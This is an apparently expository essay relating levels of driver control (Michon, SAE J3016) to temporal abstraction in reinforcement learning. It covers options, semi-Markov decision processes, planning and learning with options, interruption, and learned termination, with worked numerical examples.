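# Temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning as a basis for levels of control in AI agents

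## Levels of control and the decision model behind them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In the simplest version, the agent takes one short action, observes the result and chooses again. Temporal abstraction lets the agent also choose a course of action that lasts many time steps as if it were a single action. For example, it can choose "drive to the station" and leave the thousands of smaller choices to a procedure for getting there. Since the early 1990s, researchers have formalized this idea in several ways, including options, feudal reinforcement learning and MAXQ, all of which involve making decisions at more than one level.

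People who study drivers, design vehicles or plan campaigns have long sorted decisions into levels. In a common three-level scheme, strategic control chooses goals and routes, tactical control chooses manoeuvres, and operational control carries them out moment by moment. The names suggest that an agent's activity has boundaries where one kind of control stops and another starts. The question is whether the mathematics of temporal abstraction can locate those boundaries or only works once somebody has decided where they are.

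### Three levels of driving

Driving is the best-developed example. John Michon proposed the three levels for it in 1971 and returned to them in a 1985 critical review of driver behaviour models. *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*, a doctoral thesis by Schaap (2012), describes the levels. At the strategic level, drivers choose their destination, arrival time, means of transport and route, along with general aims such as hurrying or enjoying the ride. The tactical level, which Michon also called manoeuvring, covers passing another vehicle, turning and keeping a proper distance. At the operational level, or control level, drivers work the steering wheel, clutch and pedals.

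Diagrams of the scheme usually give each level a time constant: "long" for strategic, seconds for tactical and milliseconds for operational. These are orders of magnitude and leave wide gaps. A driver might spend half a minute deciding whether to leave the motorway early to avoid a queue. That takes longer than a manoeuvre but much less time than planning a journey, so the time constants alone do not show whether the decision is strategic or tactical.

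In ordinary driving, influence runs downwards. The route determines the lane and speed, which determine the steering angle and pedal pressure. Schaap adds that influence can also run upwards. A driver who means to turn left but finds the junction blocked has to choose a new route, so trouble with a manoeuvre reopens a strategic decision. On a slippery road, regaining control of the car comes first, and the driver temporarily drops the higher goals. But, as Schaap concedes, the scheme has no stated mechanism for influence in either direction. A formal account has to supply a rule for what makes a driver abandon a manoeuvre and how bad things must get first.

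### What the driving standard does with the levels

Michon's division appears in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document that carmakers and regulators use. It is published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, and is better known as J3016. The document uses Michon's levels to define the "dynamic driving task", the work that a driver or an automated system must do to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes all the operational and tactical functions but excludes the strategic ones, such as scheduling the trip and selecting destinations and waypoints. J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which describe how much of the driving the car does and are unrelated to Michon's levels.

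The definition then lists six subtasks and labels each one. Steering is operational, and so is accelerating and braking. Planning manoeuvres is tactical, and so is making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. Monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects and events are both labelled tactical and operational. SAE International calls the detection of and response to events a continuum of activities, which is probably accurate. This overlap doesn't weaken the standard, because both labels fall inside the dynamic driving task and no responsibility is transferred at the boundary between them.

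The line above the tactical level does matter to the standard, and SAE International draws it according to whose purposes a decision serves. Time has little to do with it, so a route computed in a fraction of a second is strategic, while an hour of keeping one's distance on a motorway is not. Decisions about whether, when and where to go, and how to get there, stay outside the task because they count as "user-determined", even when navigation software works out the route. In a driverless taxi fleet, the timing, the route and even the destination may be automated too, but these decisions remain strategic because the system pursues purposes that a dispatcher has set.

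SAE International published a new edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in September 2026. Its scope is still based on the dynamic driving task, but the short descriptions of the automation levels are new. For example, Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed under the driver's continual supervision. The subtask labels above are from the 2021 edition.

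The 2021 text also warns that the three words may have other meanings elsewhere. In military usage, for example, the operational level is above the tactical one.

### Where the accounts disagree

Writers who use Michon's terms sometimes assign the same activity to different levels. SAE International classes checking the mirrors as tactical, while Schaap classes it as operational. SAE International also counts the small steering corrections that hold a car in its lane as operational. Schaap lists "keeping the correct position on the road" among the tactical subtasks but, a few pages later, gives lane keeping as an example of an operational one. This inconsistency need not be careless, since lane keeping is a continuous activity that can be described either as a goal of the driver or as a series of steering movements.

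The number of levels also varies. Griep and Oppe, in *The analysis of driving behaviour*, use four because they separate the choice of destination and means of transport from the choice of route. Tanida and Pöppel use five, from top to bottom: a strategic level that represents the whole drive, milestones on the way to the goal, manoeuvres such as passing a car, immediate anticipation over a few seconds, and the coordination of sensing and movement. These schemes may be compatible, since they could all divide the same activity more or less finely, but then there is nothing special about having three levels.

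The levels of control may not correspond to separate mechanisms inside the driver. *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (Salvucci, 2006) describes a computer model of highway driving whose parts are derived from Michon's levels. Its control component, which corresponds to the operational level, steers by watching a point 10 metres ahead and a second point farther off, at most two seconds' travel away on a straight road, and adjusts the wheel slightly on each pass. Two other components, one that monitors surrounding traffic and one that decides on lane changes, belong to the tactical level. All three take turns on a single processor that can do only one thing at a time, and the two levels are distinguished by the content of their decisions. The model reproduced human drivers' steering and gaze during lane keeping, curves and lane changes, which is serious evidence that tactical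 and operational control can share one mechanism and one loop.

Practice can make a task automatic without changing its level, so conscious effort does not mark the boundary either. SAE International describes operational effort as split-second reactions that can be considered "pre-cognitive or innate", which fits a practised driver well. Schaap reports an experiment by Korteling in which drivers had to turn the wheel left to go right. Their normal steering was so automatic that they could not unlearn it in the time available, and they kept leaving the simulated road. But a learner in a first lesson has to think about every movement, and a commuter follows the daily route without thinking. Schaap reproduces a table by Hale, Stoop and Hommels that crosses Michon's levels with degrees of automaticity and gives a driving example in every cell. It lists the learner's steering as deliberate operational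 control and the commuter's route as automatic strategic control.

### The Markov decision process

To ask the question precisely, we need a decision model that defines "level", "duration" and "goal" exactly, or at least one where they are clearly missing. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), where an agent makes choices step by step and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

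A car stuck behind a slow lorry can be modelled with three states: behind the lorry, alongside it, and past it. The base time step, the shortest interval at which the model lets the agent act, is one second, though real overtaking takes longer than this model allows. When the car is behind the lorry, the driver can "follow", which leaves the car where it is, or "pull out". Pulling out brings the car alongside with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the gap closes and the car stays behind. When the car is alongside, the driver can "accelerate", which takes it past the lorry, or "drop back", which returns it behind the lorry. All four are primitive actions, meaning that each lasts exactly one base time step.

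Rewards are numbers that the designer attaches to what happens. Here, each second spent behind or alongside the lorry has a reward of −1, and pulling out adds another −1 for the risk, making −2 in total. Once the car is past, all further rewards are zero. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If gaps became more likely the longer the driver waited, the three states would not be enough, and the state would also have to include the waiting time.

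A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. The agent compares policies by the total reward it can expect from each, counting later rewards for less. The discount factor γ sets how much less. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. In a task that may never end, γ must be at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from that state onwards.

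Computing a value looks as if it required adding up an endless series. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids this by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next. For a policy π that always takes the same action in a given state,

Vπ(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′)

where r is the expected reward for the step, p is the probability of arriving in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being here is the reward for this step plus the discounted average value of wherever the step leads.

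Let γ be 0.9. If the driver follows the lorry for ever, the equation reads V = −1 + 0.9V, which gives V = −10. Now suppose the driver pulls out whenever behind and accelerates whenever alongside. The value of being alongside is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The value of being behind satisfies

V = −2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × V) = −2.72 + 0.18V

so V is about −3.32, and overtaking is much better than following for ever. It is also better than waiting a second and then overtaking, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−3.32), or about −3.99. The best policy satisfies a second form of the Bellman equation, in which the agent takes the best action at every step:

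V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The best manoeuvre depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0.5 and the road, the lorry and the rewards stay the same, following for ever is worth −2 and the overtaking policy about −2.67, so the driver should keep following.

A discount factor of 0.9 per second also makes the driver very short-sighted. A reward a minute away counts for less than a five-hundredth of its size, so arriving on time an hour later has practically no influence on what the driver does now. A driver who cares about rewards an hour away needs a factor very close to 1. Even then, a method that updates every state once per sweep with the one-step Bellman equation passes information about a reward back only one step each time. If each step lasts one second, a reward at the end of an hour's drive takes 3,600 sweeps to affect the choice at the start. Actions that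 span many steps reduce the number of sweeps needed, which is one of the main reasons researchers wanted them.

Nothing in the lorry example is marked as strategic, tactical or operational. "Pull out" looks tactical because the modeller chose manoeuvres as the primitive actions. Another modeller could build an equally valid MDP with a time step of a twentieth of a second, where the primitive actions are small turns of the wheel and changes of pedal pressure. In that model, "pull out" would be a pattern in a long run of smaller actions rather than an action itself.

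The modeller is just as free to choose the time step. Suppose the base time step in the lorry example is halved. To keep the value of a second's delay unchanged, the discount factor per step must become the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, and the reward for each half-second behind the lorry must become about −0.513. Following for ever is then still worth −10, although each step is half as long. Working software involves the same choice. In the traffic simulator that OpenTrafficSim's *Tactical planner* documents, a strategical planner supplies a tactical planner, which issues an operational plan. The vehicle makes its next decision when that plan ends, unless it interrupts the plan earlier. The simulator uses Michon's terms, but the interval between decisions depends on how long a programmer lets a plan run.

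### Absolute and relative criteria

A rule for dividing the levels could be based on duration, on which level sets goals for which, or on which procedure calls which. Such a rule could achieve two quite different things.

A criterion for separating levels is absolute if it puts the boundaries in the same place under every adequate description of the agent and its task. A description is adequate here if it gives the right rewards and the right probabilities for what the agent does and what follows. Adequate descriptions may still differ in their base time step, in what they treat as a single action, and in how many named procedures they contain. A criterion is relative if it fixes the boundaries only after something else, such as the base time step, has been chosen.

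The equator and the Greenwich meridian illustrate the difference. The Earth's rotation fixes the equator, while a conference in 1884 chose the Greenwich meridian as the zero point for longitude. Longitude is still exact and useful to sailors, even though it rests on a convention. A relative criterion for levels of control could likewise be precise and useful, but it would be a mistake to read its boundaries as facts about the agent that existed before anyone chose the convention.

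Three tests help to tell which kind of criterion one has.

One way to test a proposed rule for separating levels of control is to change the base time step and see whether the boundary still falls between the same decisions. The new description has the same car, driver and road but a clock that ticks twice or ten times as fast, with the discount factor and rewards adjusted as above so that the situation itself does not change. For example, if the rule defines operational control as whatever takes a single step, one would have to check whether "pull out" stays on the same side of the boundary.

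The test adds an intermediate subroutine to see whether the boundary stays in place and on which side of it the new procedure falls. In one description, the procedure for overtaking sends commands straight to the wheel and the pedals. In another, it calls a procedure named "change lane", once to move out and once to move back, and that procedure sends the same commands at the same moments. An observer could not tell the two cars apart. Griep and Oppe's fourth level and Tanida and Pöppel's fifth suggest that researchers routinely make such insertions when describing the same activity.

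One test is to change the driver's goal or behaviour, keep the vehicle and roads the same, and see whether the line between levels moves with the driver's purposes. The driver might aim to leave at the next exit instead of arriving early, or keep the same aim but adopt a different style of driving. A driver who would have overtaken a lorry may now do better to follow it.

Changing the goal alters the task, whereas a new clock or an extra subroutine alters only the description. If a boundary moves under either of those two changes, it depends on the description, and the criterion behind it is relative. A boundary that moves with the goal could still be absolute for each goal, but it would then belong to an agent pursuing a particular aim in a particular way, and could not be found from the agent's construction alone. One failure under a change of description shows that a criterion is relative,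 but a criterion that passes all three tests might still fail under an untried redescription.

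## Options and semi-Markov decision processes

In the lorry example, "pull out" was a single action in one model and a pattern of small steering movements in another. An option lets the agent choose the whole pattern as a single action while keeping the small movements in the model. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option as a course of action that may last any number of base time steps. They wanted the smallest addition to reinforcement learning that would cover such actions, and their definition is still the usual one.

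### The three parts of an option

An option consists of an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition. The initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy chooses the primitive actions while the option runs. The termination condition, written β, gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in a state.

For the car behind the lorry, an "overtake" option could have the initiation set {behind, alongside}. Its policy is to pull out when behind and accelerate when alongside. Its termination probability β is 0 in both states and 1 once the car is past.

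Suppose the driver starts this option behind the lorry. The first action is "pull out", and one second later the car is alongside with probability 0.8 or still behind with probability 0.2. The termination condition β is 0 in either new state, so the option continues, and the driver accelerates if alongside or tries again to pull out if not. When the car is past the lorry, β is 1, so the option ends and the policy over options selects the next one. Overtaking takes two seconds with probability 0.8, three seconds with probability 0.16, and longer with probability 0.04.

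A fixed sequence of actions, "pull out, then accelerate", would fail whenever the gap closed, because the driver would then try to accelerate with the lorry still directly ahead. An option's policy responds to the state at every step, so the same option covers both successful and failed attempts to pull out. The termination probability β can also lie between 0 and 1. If it were 0.3 in the state "behind", the driver would give up after 30% of failed attempts.

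The initiation set also saves the designer work. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot with a hand-written procedure for docking with its battery charger. The procedure has to work only where the charger is in sight, so the designer limits the initiation set to those states and makes the option stop if the robot leaves them.

### Timeouts and semi-Markov options

"Overtake" is a Markov option, so the next action and the chance of stopping depend only on the present state. It therefore can't express a rule that the driver should give up after three failed attempts to pull out. The car is in the state "behind" after both the first failure and the third, and β has only one value for that state. A timeout also depends on more than the present state, because it requires a count of the steps since the option began.

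Sutton and colleagues therefore allow semi-Markov options, whose actions and termination may depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but on nothing earlier. A designer can instead keep the option Markov by putting the count into the state, which adds states. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) mentions another way, replacing a limit of, say, ten steps with a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step. If nothing else ends the option, its average length is still ten steps, but the length varies much more from run to run. One run in ten ends after the first step, and about one in eight lasts longer than twenty.

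Joining two options can also produce a semi-Markov option. A robot might have one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down, and the two may require different actions when the hand is in the same position. If the designer joins them into a single option, the right action depends on which half the robot is carrying out, and the present state does not contain that information.

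### Why an MDP with options is a semi-Markov decision process

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision process whose actions may take varying amounts of time. Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, adapted reinforcement learning to SMDPs to control queues and route traffic in computer networks. In their test problem, each arriving customer had to be sent to one of two servers, and the next decision came when another customer arrived, which could be at any moment. An SMDP has a probability distribution for the time each transition takes, as well as one for the next state, and it discounts rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. If every transition takes exactly one unit of time, the SMDP is an ordinary MDP.

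Sutton and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any MDP and any fixed set of options defined on it, if the agent chooses only among those options and runs each one until it terminates, the resulting decision process is an SMDP.

The proof shows that the MDP and its options supply everything that defines an SMDP. The SMDP's states are the states of the MDP, and its actions are the options. An SMDP also needs, for each state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken. Once an option starts in a given state, its policy and termination condition, together with the MDP's probabilities, determine both. Earlier events can't change them, because the MDP is Markov and a semi-Markov option depends only on events since it started. If the overtaking option depended on how many lorries the driver had passed that morning,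 the proof would fail because the starting state would no longer determine the reward and the distribution.

Sutton and colleagues say the result follows almost directly from the definitions, and they credit Ronald Parr with a detailed proof of a very similar one. The result is useful because methods for planning and learning in SMDPs already existed, with proofs that they converge, and all of them apply to options.

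The theorem requires a fixed set of options, so adding an option creates a different SMDP. It also requires the agent to run each option until it terminates. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the SMDP view no longer holds if the agent can interrupt an option or blends several options to choose one action, so they mostly work with the underlying MDP.

The theorem holds whichever options the set contains. For driving, these could include "overtake" or "circle the roundabout until a coin comes up heads". The theorem therefore cannot show that one way of dividing driving into courses of action is the right one.

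### Predicting what an option will do

To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict how much reward it will collect along the way and where it will end. Sutton and colleagues use a reward model R and a state-prediction model P. For an option o that starts in state s and lasts k steps,

R(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ × Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ on the second and so on, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over all possible durations k. P combines how likely the option is to end in s′ with how long that takes, because it multiplies each probability by the discount for the delay.

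Suppose that γ is 0.9, every step has a reward of −1, and the option always ends in the same state, after two steps or four with equal probability. In the short case the discounted reward is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. In the long case it is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439. The reward model is the average of the two:

R = 0.5 × (−1.9) + 0.5 × (−3.439) = −2.6695

The state-prediction model is the average of the two discounts:

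P = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.6561 = 0.73305

If the state where the option ends has a value of 10, choosing the option is worth −2.6695 + 0.73305 × 10 = 4.661.

Discounting makes P only 0.73305, even though the option is certain to end in that state. *The Termination Critic* (2019) describes the state-prediction model as a "sub-probability distribution", meaning that its entries add up to less than 1.

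The model has to include the whole distribution of durations, because using only the average, which is three steps, gives a slightly wrong value. A course of action that always took three steps would be worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. An agent that planned with averages would therefore prefer an alternative worth 4.6, even though the option is worth more.

With these models, the Bellman equation for options has the same form as the one for primitive actions:

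V(s) = max over o of [ R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the states in which the option might end. γ does not appear separately because P already contains it. For a primitive action, P is γ times the ordinary transition probability, and the equation reduces to the one for MDPs. The equation for evaluating a particular policy over options, instead of the best one, replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the probability of choosing each option.

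An agent that knows the one-step model does not have to list every possible duration. *The Termination Critic* gives both models in a recursive form, in which the option takes one step and then either ends or carries on from the new state. From alongside the lorry, "overtake" finishes in one step, so P(past | alongside) is 0.9. From behind it,

P(past | behind) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × P(past | behind))

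which gives about 0.79. The reward model from behind is about −3.32, the value already calculated for the policy of always overtaking.

### Planning in four rooms

Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options in a small grid of four rooms connected by hallways one cell wide. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other reward is 0, and γ is 0.9.

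Each room has two exits and one option for reaching each exit, making eight hallway options in total. The agent can start an option anywhere in its room or in the hallway at the other exit. The option's policy follows the shortest path to its target hallway while keeping the chance of entering the other hallway low. The option ends when the agent leaves the room, and both hallways count as outside. The researchers wrote these options by hand and supplied exact models of them.

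They then planned by value iteration, applying the Bellman equation to every cell repeatedly until the values settled. The goal started with a value of 1 and every other cell with 0.

In the first test, the goal was in a hallway. With primitive actions, the region of accurate values grew by one cell per iteration, so after two iterations most of the grid was still at 0. With the hallway options alone, the two rooms next to the goal had accurate values after one iteration, and the whole grid had them after two. The values changed slightly after that, but the policy was already complete and optimal.

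The hallway options required even less computation per iteration, because only two were available in a typical cell, compared with four primitive actions, and each led to two possible end states instead of four. But Sutton and colleagues say this case was particularly favourable because some of the options ended exactly at the goal.

In the second test, the goal was inside a room. No hallway option ends there, so planning with those options alone could not completely solve the task. The planner therefore used primitive actions as well. For the first two iterations, accurate values spread from the goal one cell at a time. Once they reached a hallway, the hallway options spread them through the grid a room at a time. By the fourth iteration, the values were close to correct everywhere. Primitive actions alone would have given non-zero values only to cells within three steps of the goal.

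One corner cell shows how the two kinds of option combined. In the third iteration, its value came from a roundabout plan of going up to a hallway and then back down to the goal. A more direct route replaced this plan in the next iteration.

### What planning with options guarantees and costs

If the option models are correct, a plan made with them achieves, on average, exactly the value the planner computed. Sutton and colleagues call this the value achievement property. Planning methods that merge states generally lack it, even when their models are correct. For example, a planner might treat each room as a single state and use the average time to cross it. An agent that entered in a far corner would then take longer than the planner predicted. Option models keep the cells separate, so the prediction is correct for the cell the agent is in.

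Even with this property, the planner finds only the best policy that uses the options it has, and a policy over primitive actions may be better. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which might fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Adding all the primitive actions to the set of options makes the best policy available again but gives the planner more choices to compare.

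Those extra choices can slow planning down. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau et al., 2013; first presented in 1998) measured this in a maze with 121 states and 11 rooms, using macro-actions that are options ending when the agent leaves a room. One iteration took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions and 0.12 seconds with the macro-actions added, so adding them saves time only if planning then needs far fewer iterations.

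Whether adding macro-actions speeds up planning depends on the starting values. If these are too low, a macro-action can raise the estimates across a whole room in one update, as in the four-room grid. If they are at or above the correct values in every state, added macro-actions can never reduce the number of iterations and may increase it. The planner takes the maximum over the available choices, and adding choices can't lower that maximum, so the estimates fall toward the correct values no faster than before. Hauskrecht and colleagues also found that, with poor starting values, planning in their maze was slower with the added macro-actions than without them.

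They got better results by removing the primitive actions and keeping only the states on the borders between rooms. One iteration then took 0.019 seconds, and the policies were nearly optimal. *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, by McGovern, Precup and colleagues, describes a larger problem in which a reconnaissance plane must photograph as many sites as it can in changing weather before its fuel runs out. If the actions are tiny movements, the problem has billions of state-action pairs, too many for ordinary planning. Options that fly the plane to a site or back to base reduce these to 874,800, and the researchers could compute the values at the sites exactly.

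These figures leave out the work of making the options. For the 121-state maze, Hauskrecht and colleagues spent 24.47 seconds building macro-actions and their models, then solved versions of the task with 25 randomly chosen goals. Solving each version took an average of 4.89 seconds with a mixed model that used primitive actions only in the room that had changed, compared with 5.94 seconds without macro-actions. It took 24 tasks for the time saved to make up for the preparation, and the solutions were somewhat worse, with an average expected cost of 10.72 instead of 9.96.

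### Learning from completed options

An agent without models can learn the value of each option by trying it. Q-learning is a standard method for primitive actions. It keeps an estimate Q of the value of taking each action in each state, and corrects it after every step. The SMDP version, which Bradtke and Duff introduced, makes one correction each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max over o′ of Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

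Here r is the discounted reward collected during the option, k is the number of steps it took, s′ is the state where it ended, and α is the step size, which sets how far each new result moves the estimate.

If the option that lasts two or four steps has a current estimate of 4 and α is 0.5, a two-step run gives new evidence of −1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 and raises the estimate to 5.1. A four-step run would instead give −3.439 + 0.6561 × 10 = 3.122 and lower the estimate from 4 to 3.561. Over many runs, the evidence averages 4.661, the value computed from the models, but the agent doesn't have to build those models. The estimates converge to the correct values for the given set of options under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning, which concern the step sizes and how often the agent tries each option.

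Sutton and colleagues tried this in the four rooms. The agent started in the upper left corner and usually chose the option with the highest estimated value, but one time in ten chose at random. In every case, the hallway options helped it reach the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. When the goal was in a hallway, this advantage lasted throughout the experiment. When the goal was inside a room, the agent that had only hallway options ended up doing worst, because the best it could do was go back and forth between hallways until a noisy move happened to land it on the goal.

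Options help an agent explore when they lead to useful states, but can otherwise hinder it. McGovern and colleagues likewise conclude that adding options can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how well they suit the task.

### Learning from fragments

SMDP Q-learning learns little from a long option. If an option runs for a thousand steps, the agent makes only one update, at the end, and learns nothing about options it did not run. Intra-option learning avoids this by learning from the individual steps within the option.

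Suppose the agent is in one of the four rooms and moves left. If both hallway options for that room would also have moved left from that cell, the step is evidence about both of them, as well as about the primitive action "left". It makes no difference which of these the agent had actually chosen. After each step, the agent updates every option o that would have taken the same action:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

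U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max over o′ of Q(s′, o′)

Here r is the reward for that single step, and U is the value of arriving in s′ while following o. With probability 1 − β(s′), the option continues, and its value is the current estimate for o in s′. With probability β(s′), it ends, and the agent can choose the best option available.

Sutton and colleagues sketch a proof that the estimates converge to the correct values whichever options the agent runs, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers Markov options whose policies always choose the same action in the same state. The agent may have to run a semi-Markov option to its end before evaluating it. A timeout makes an option semi-Markov, which is a reason to consider the constant chance of stopping instead.

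In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh tested intra-option learning in the four-rooms environment. In one experiment, the agent chose only primitive actions, at random, and still learned the values of all eight hallway options. SMDP Q-learning would have learned nothing about these options, because the agent never ran one. In another experiment, the agent could also choose hallway options, which allowed a direct comparison. Intra-option learning reached accurate values much faster than SMDP Q-learning, and faster than a variant of SMDP Q-learning that also updates the values of the primitive actions taken along the way.

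The same idea works for learning the models R and P, and it was again faster than waiting for options to finish. Later work extends it beyond small grids and discounted rewards. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) repeats the experiment for tasks that never end, where the aim is to maximize average reward per step. The agent again learned the values of the hallway options by taking only primitive actions. *Flexible Option Learning* (2021) extends the updates to neural networks and adds a setting that controls how far the agent updates all relevant options rather than only the one it is following.

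These convergence proofs did not show how long learning would take. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) proved the first bounds on how quickly the methods converge when the goal is to maximize average reward. For both methods, the mean squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. But the bound for learning from completed options has an extra term, because the agent also has to estimate how long each option takes and how much reward it earns per step. That term grows with the number of options and the spread of their durations. The analysis assumes that the learner updates every state-option pair at once, which an agent moving through the world cannot do, so the bounds are useful for comparing the difficulty of the two methods but not for predicting how long a real robot would take to learn.

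### What the definition permits

A primitive action is also an option. It can start wherever the action is available, its policy always chooses that action, and β is 1 everywhere, so it stops after one step. An agent can therefore have "brake" and "drive to the station" in the same set of options and compare their values directly. Sutton and colleagues chose the word "option" partly because it does not imply a long course of action.

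Options can also select other options. "Drive to the station" could call "overtake", which could call "change lane", and the definition allows any number of layers. The higher options are generally semi-Markov, even if all the lower ones are Markov, because what happens next depends on which lower option is running.

Sutton and colleagues say in a footnote that the base system could be an SMDP instead of an MDP, with only technical changes to the theory. A designer can then use the options from one model as the basic actions of another and build longer options from them, so what counts as a basic action depends on which model the designer starts with.

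Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, builds a system of this kind for a language model that writes code with unfamiliar software libraries. The primitive actions are tokens, the short pieces of text the model produces one at a time. The first options are calls to single library functions, and later ones are patterns of two to four calls. Kadam relies on Theorem 1 to treat the choice among options as an SMDP. A length limit ends any option that runs too long, like the driver's timeout.

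Training goes in stages. An option joins the action set for the next stage only if the model has used it successfully often enough, across at least five different tasks. Single tokens remain available at every stage, so by the end of training the model chooses from one list of tokens, function calls and patterns of calls. On 12 libraries it had not seen, the model solved 61.4% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 52.7% after similar training without options, and its programs were 27% shorter.

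## When to stop an option

An option creates a higher level of control only if the agent sticks with it for a while, so whether that level exists in practice depends on when options stop. Suppose the driver behind the lorry picks "overtake", then picks again from the whole list of options every second. If the agent reconsiders its option at every step like this, earlier choices don't constrain later ones, and a policy over primitive actions could produce exactly the same driving. A driver who commits to an option might accelerate or drop back when alongside the lorry, depending on which option they had started.

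### The interruption theorem

The planning and learning methods for SMDPs hold the agent to each option until its termination condition ends it. But the values they compute can also show, at every step on the way, whether carrying on is still a good idea. Let μ be the policy over options. Q(s, o) is the value of continuing option o from state s and following μ afterwards, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh with μ in that state. Interruption means stopping the option whenever

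Q(s, o) < V(s)

even if β would have let it run. For example, a driver may be following the lorry under an option that has one second left, and plan to overtake after that. By the earlier figures, continuing is worth about −3.99 and overtaking at once about −3.32, so the driver should stop following now.

Sutton and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that interrupting in this way never lowers the value of any state, and raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption. The result holds for any MDP, any set of options and any Markov policy over them. For a semi-Markov option, Q depends on both the state and the option's history. The agent doesn't have to interrupt at every opportunity, so it can interrupt only where it is sure of the comparison, without knowing Q everywhere.

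The proof replaces one option at a time. Suppose the agent uses the interrupting version only for the option it is about to start, and then goes back to μ. Runs without an interruption are unchanged. In the other runs, the agent reaches a state s where continuing is worth Q(s, o), and it chooses again instead, which is worth V(s). The agent interrupts only when V(s) is greater than Q(s, o), so the average over all runs can't be lower than before. The same argument applies to each later option. Repeating the replacement indefinitely turns μ into a policy that always uses the interrupting versions, without lowering its value.

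### Two demonstrations

*Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, describes the problem as it often arises in robotics, where engineers already have several controllers, each good at one subtask, and must decide when to switch between them.

Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task in which an agent has to cross a flat area to a goal as quickly as possible, moving 0.01 units per step in any direction. The agent has seven options. Each option heads straight for one landmark, works only within a certain distance of it and ends on arrival. One landmark is at the goal. The best plan that follows every option to its end takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns toward the next landmark before reaching the current one and arrives at the goal in 474 steps. The best policy over primitive actions takes 425 steps, so interruption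 removes 126 of the 175 extra steps in the original plan.

In the other demonstration, the agent pushes a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. The first option brings the mass to rest at position 1. The second brings it to rest at position 2 but can start only from positions beyond 0.5. Each option ends only when both position and velocity are within 0.0001 of their targets. An agent that finishes the first option must brake the mass almost to a standstill halfway and then accelerate it again, so the whole trip takes over 200 steps. An agent that can interrupt the first option switches to the second while the mass is still moving and completes the trip in 121 steps.

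Neither agent needed new options or new values. Sutton and colleagues call interruption "a nearly free improvement", because comparing a few known values at each step takes far less computation than finding them. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* extends interruption to the average-reward setting.

### When reconsidering is free

An agent could go further and pick the option with the highest value at every step. If its values are correct and checking them takes no time or computation, the theorem implies that committing to an option never raises value, though it does no harm when the agent would have picked the same option again anyway.

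Sutton and colleagues argue that long options are still useful even if the agent never follows one for more than one step, because they help it find the values. An agent in the four rooms, for example, could find the values quickly by planning with hallway options before it moves, then use those values to choose again in every cell.

The reply is a good defence of options as a way to plan. But it leaves the higher level only in the agent's calculations, since the agent never has to stay with a hallway option once a better one is available. The agent has a reason to commit to an option only if its value estimates are unreliable or if checking for a better option takes time or computation.

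### Learning when to stop

In these demonstrations, people wrote the options by hand. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the agent instead learns the options' policies, their termination conditions and the policy over options together from the task reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. Every option can start in every state, so the agent has no initiation sets to learn.

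After each primitive action, the agent updates its value estimates, which form the "critic". It then adjusts the policy of the running option to favour actions with higher values. To adjust the termination condition, it computes the option's advantage in the new state s′:

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Bacon and colleagues prove that the agent can increase its expected reward by moving the parameters ϑ of the termination condition in the direction

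−(∂β(s′)/∂ϑ) × A(s′, o)

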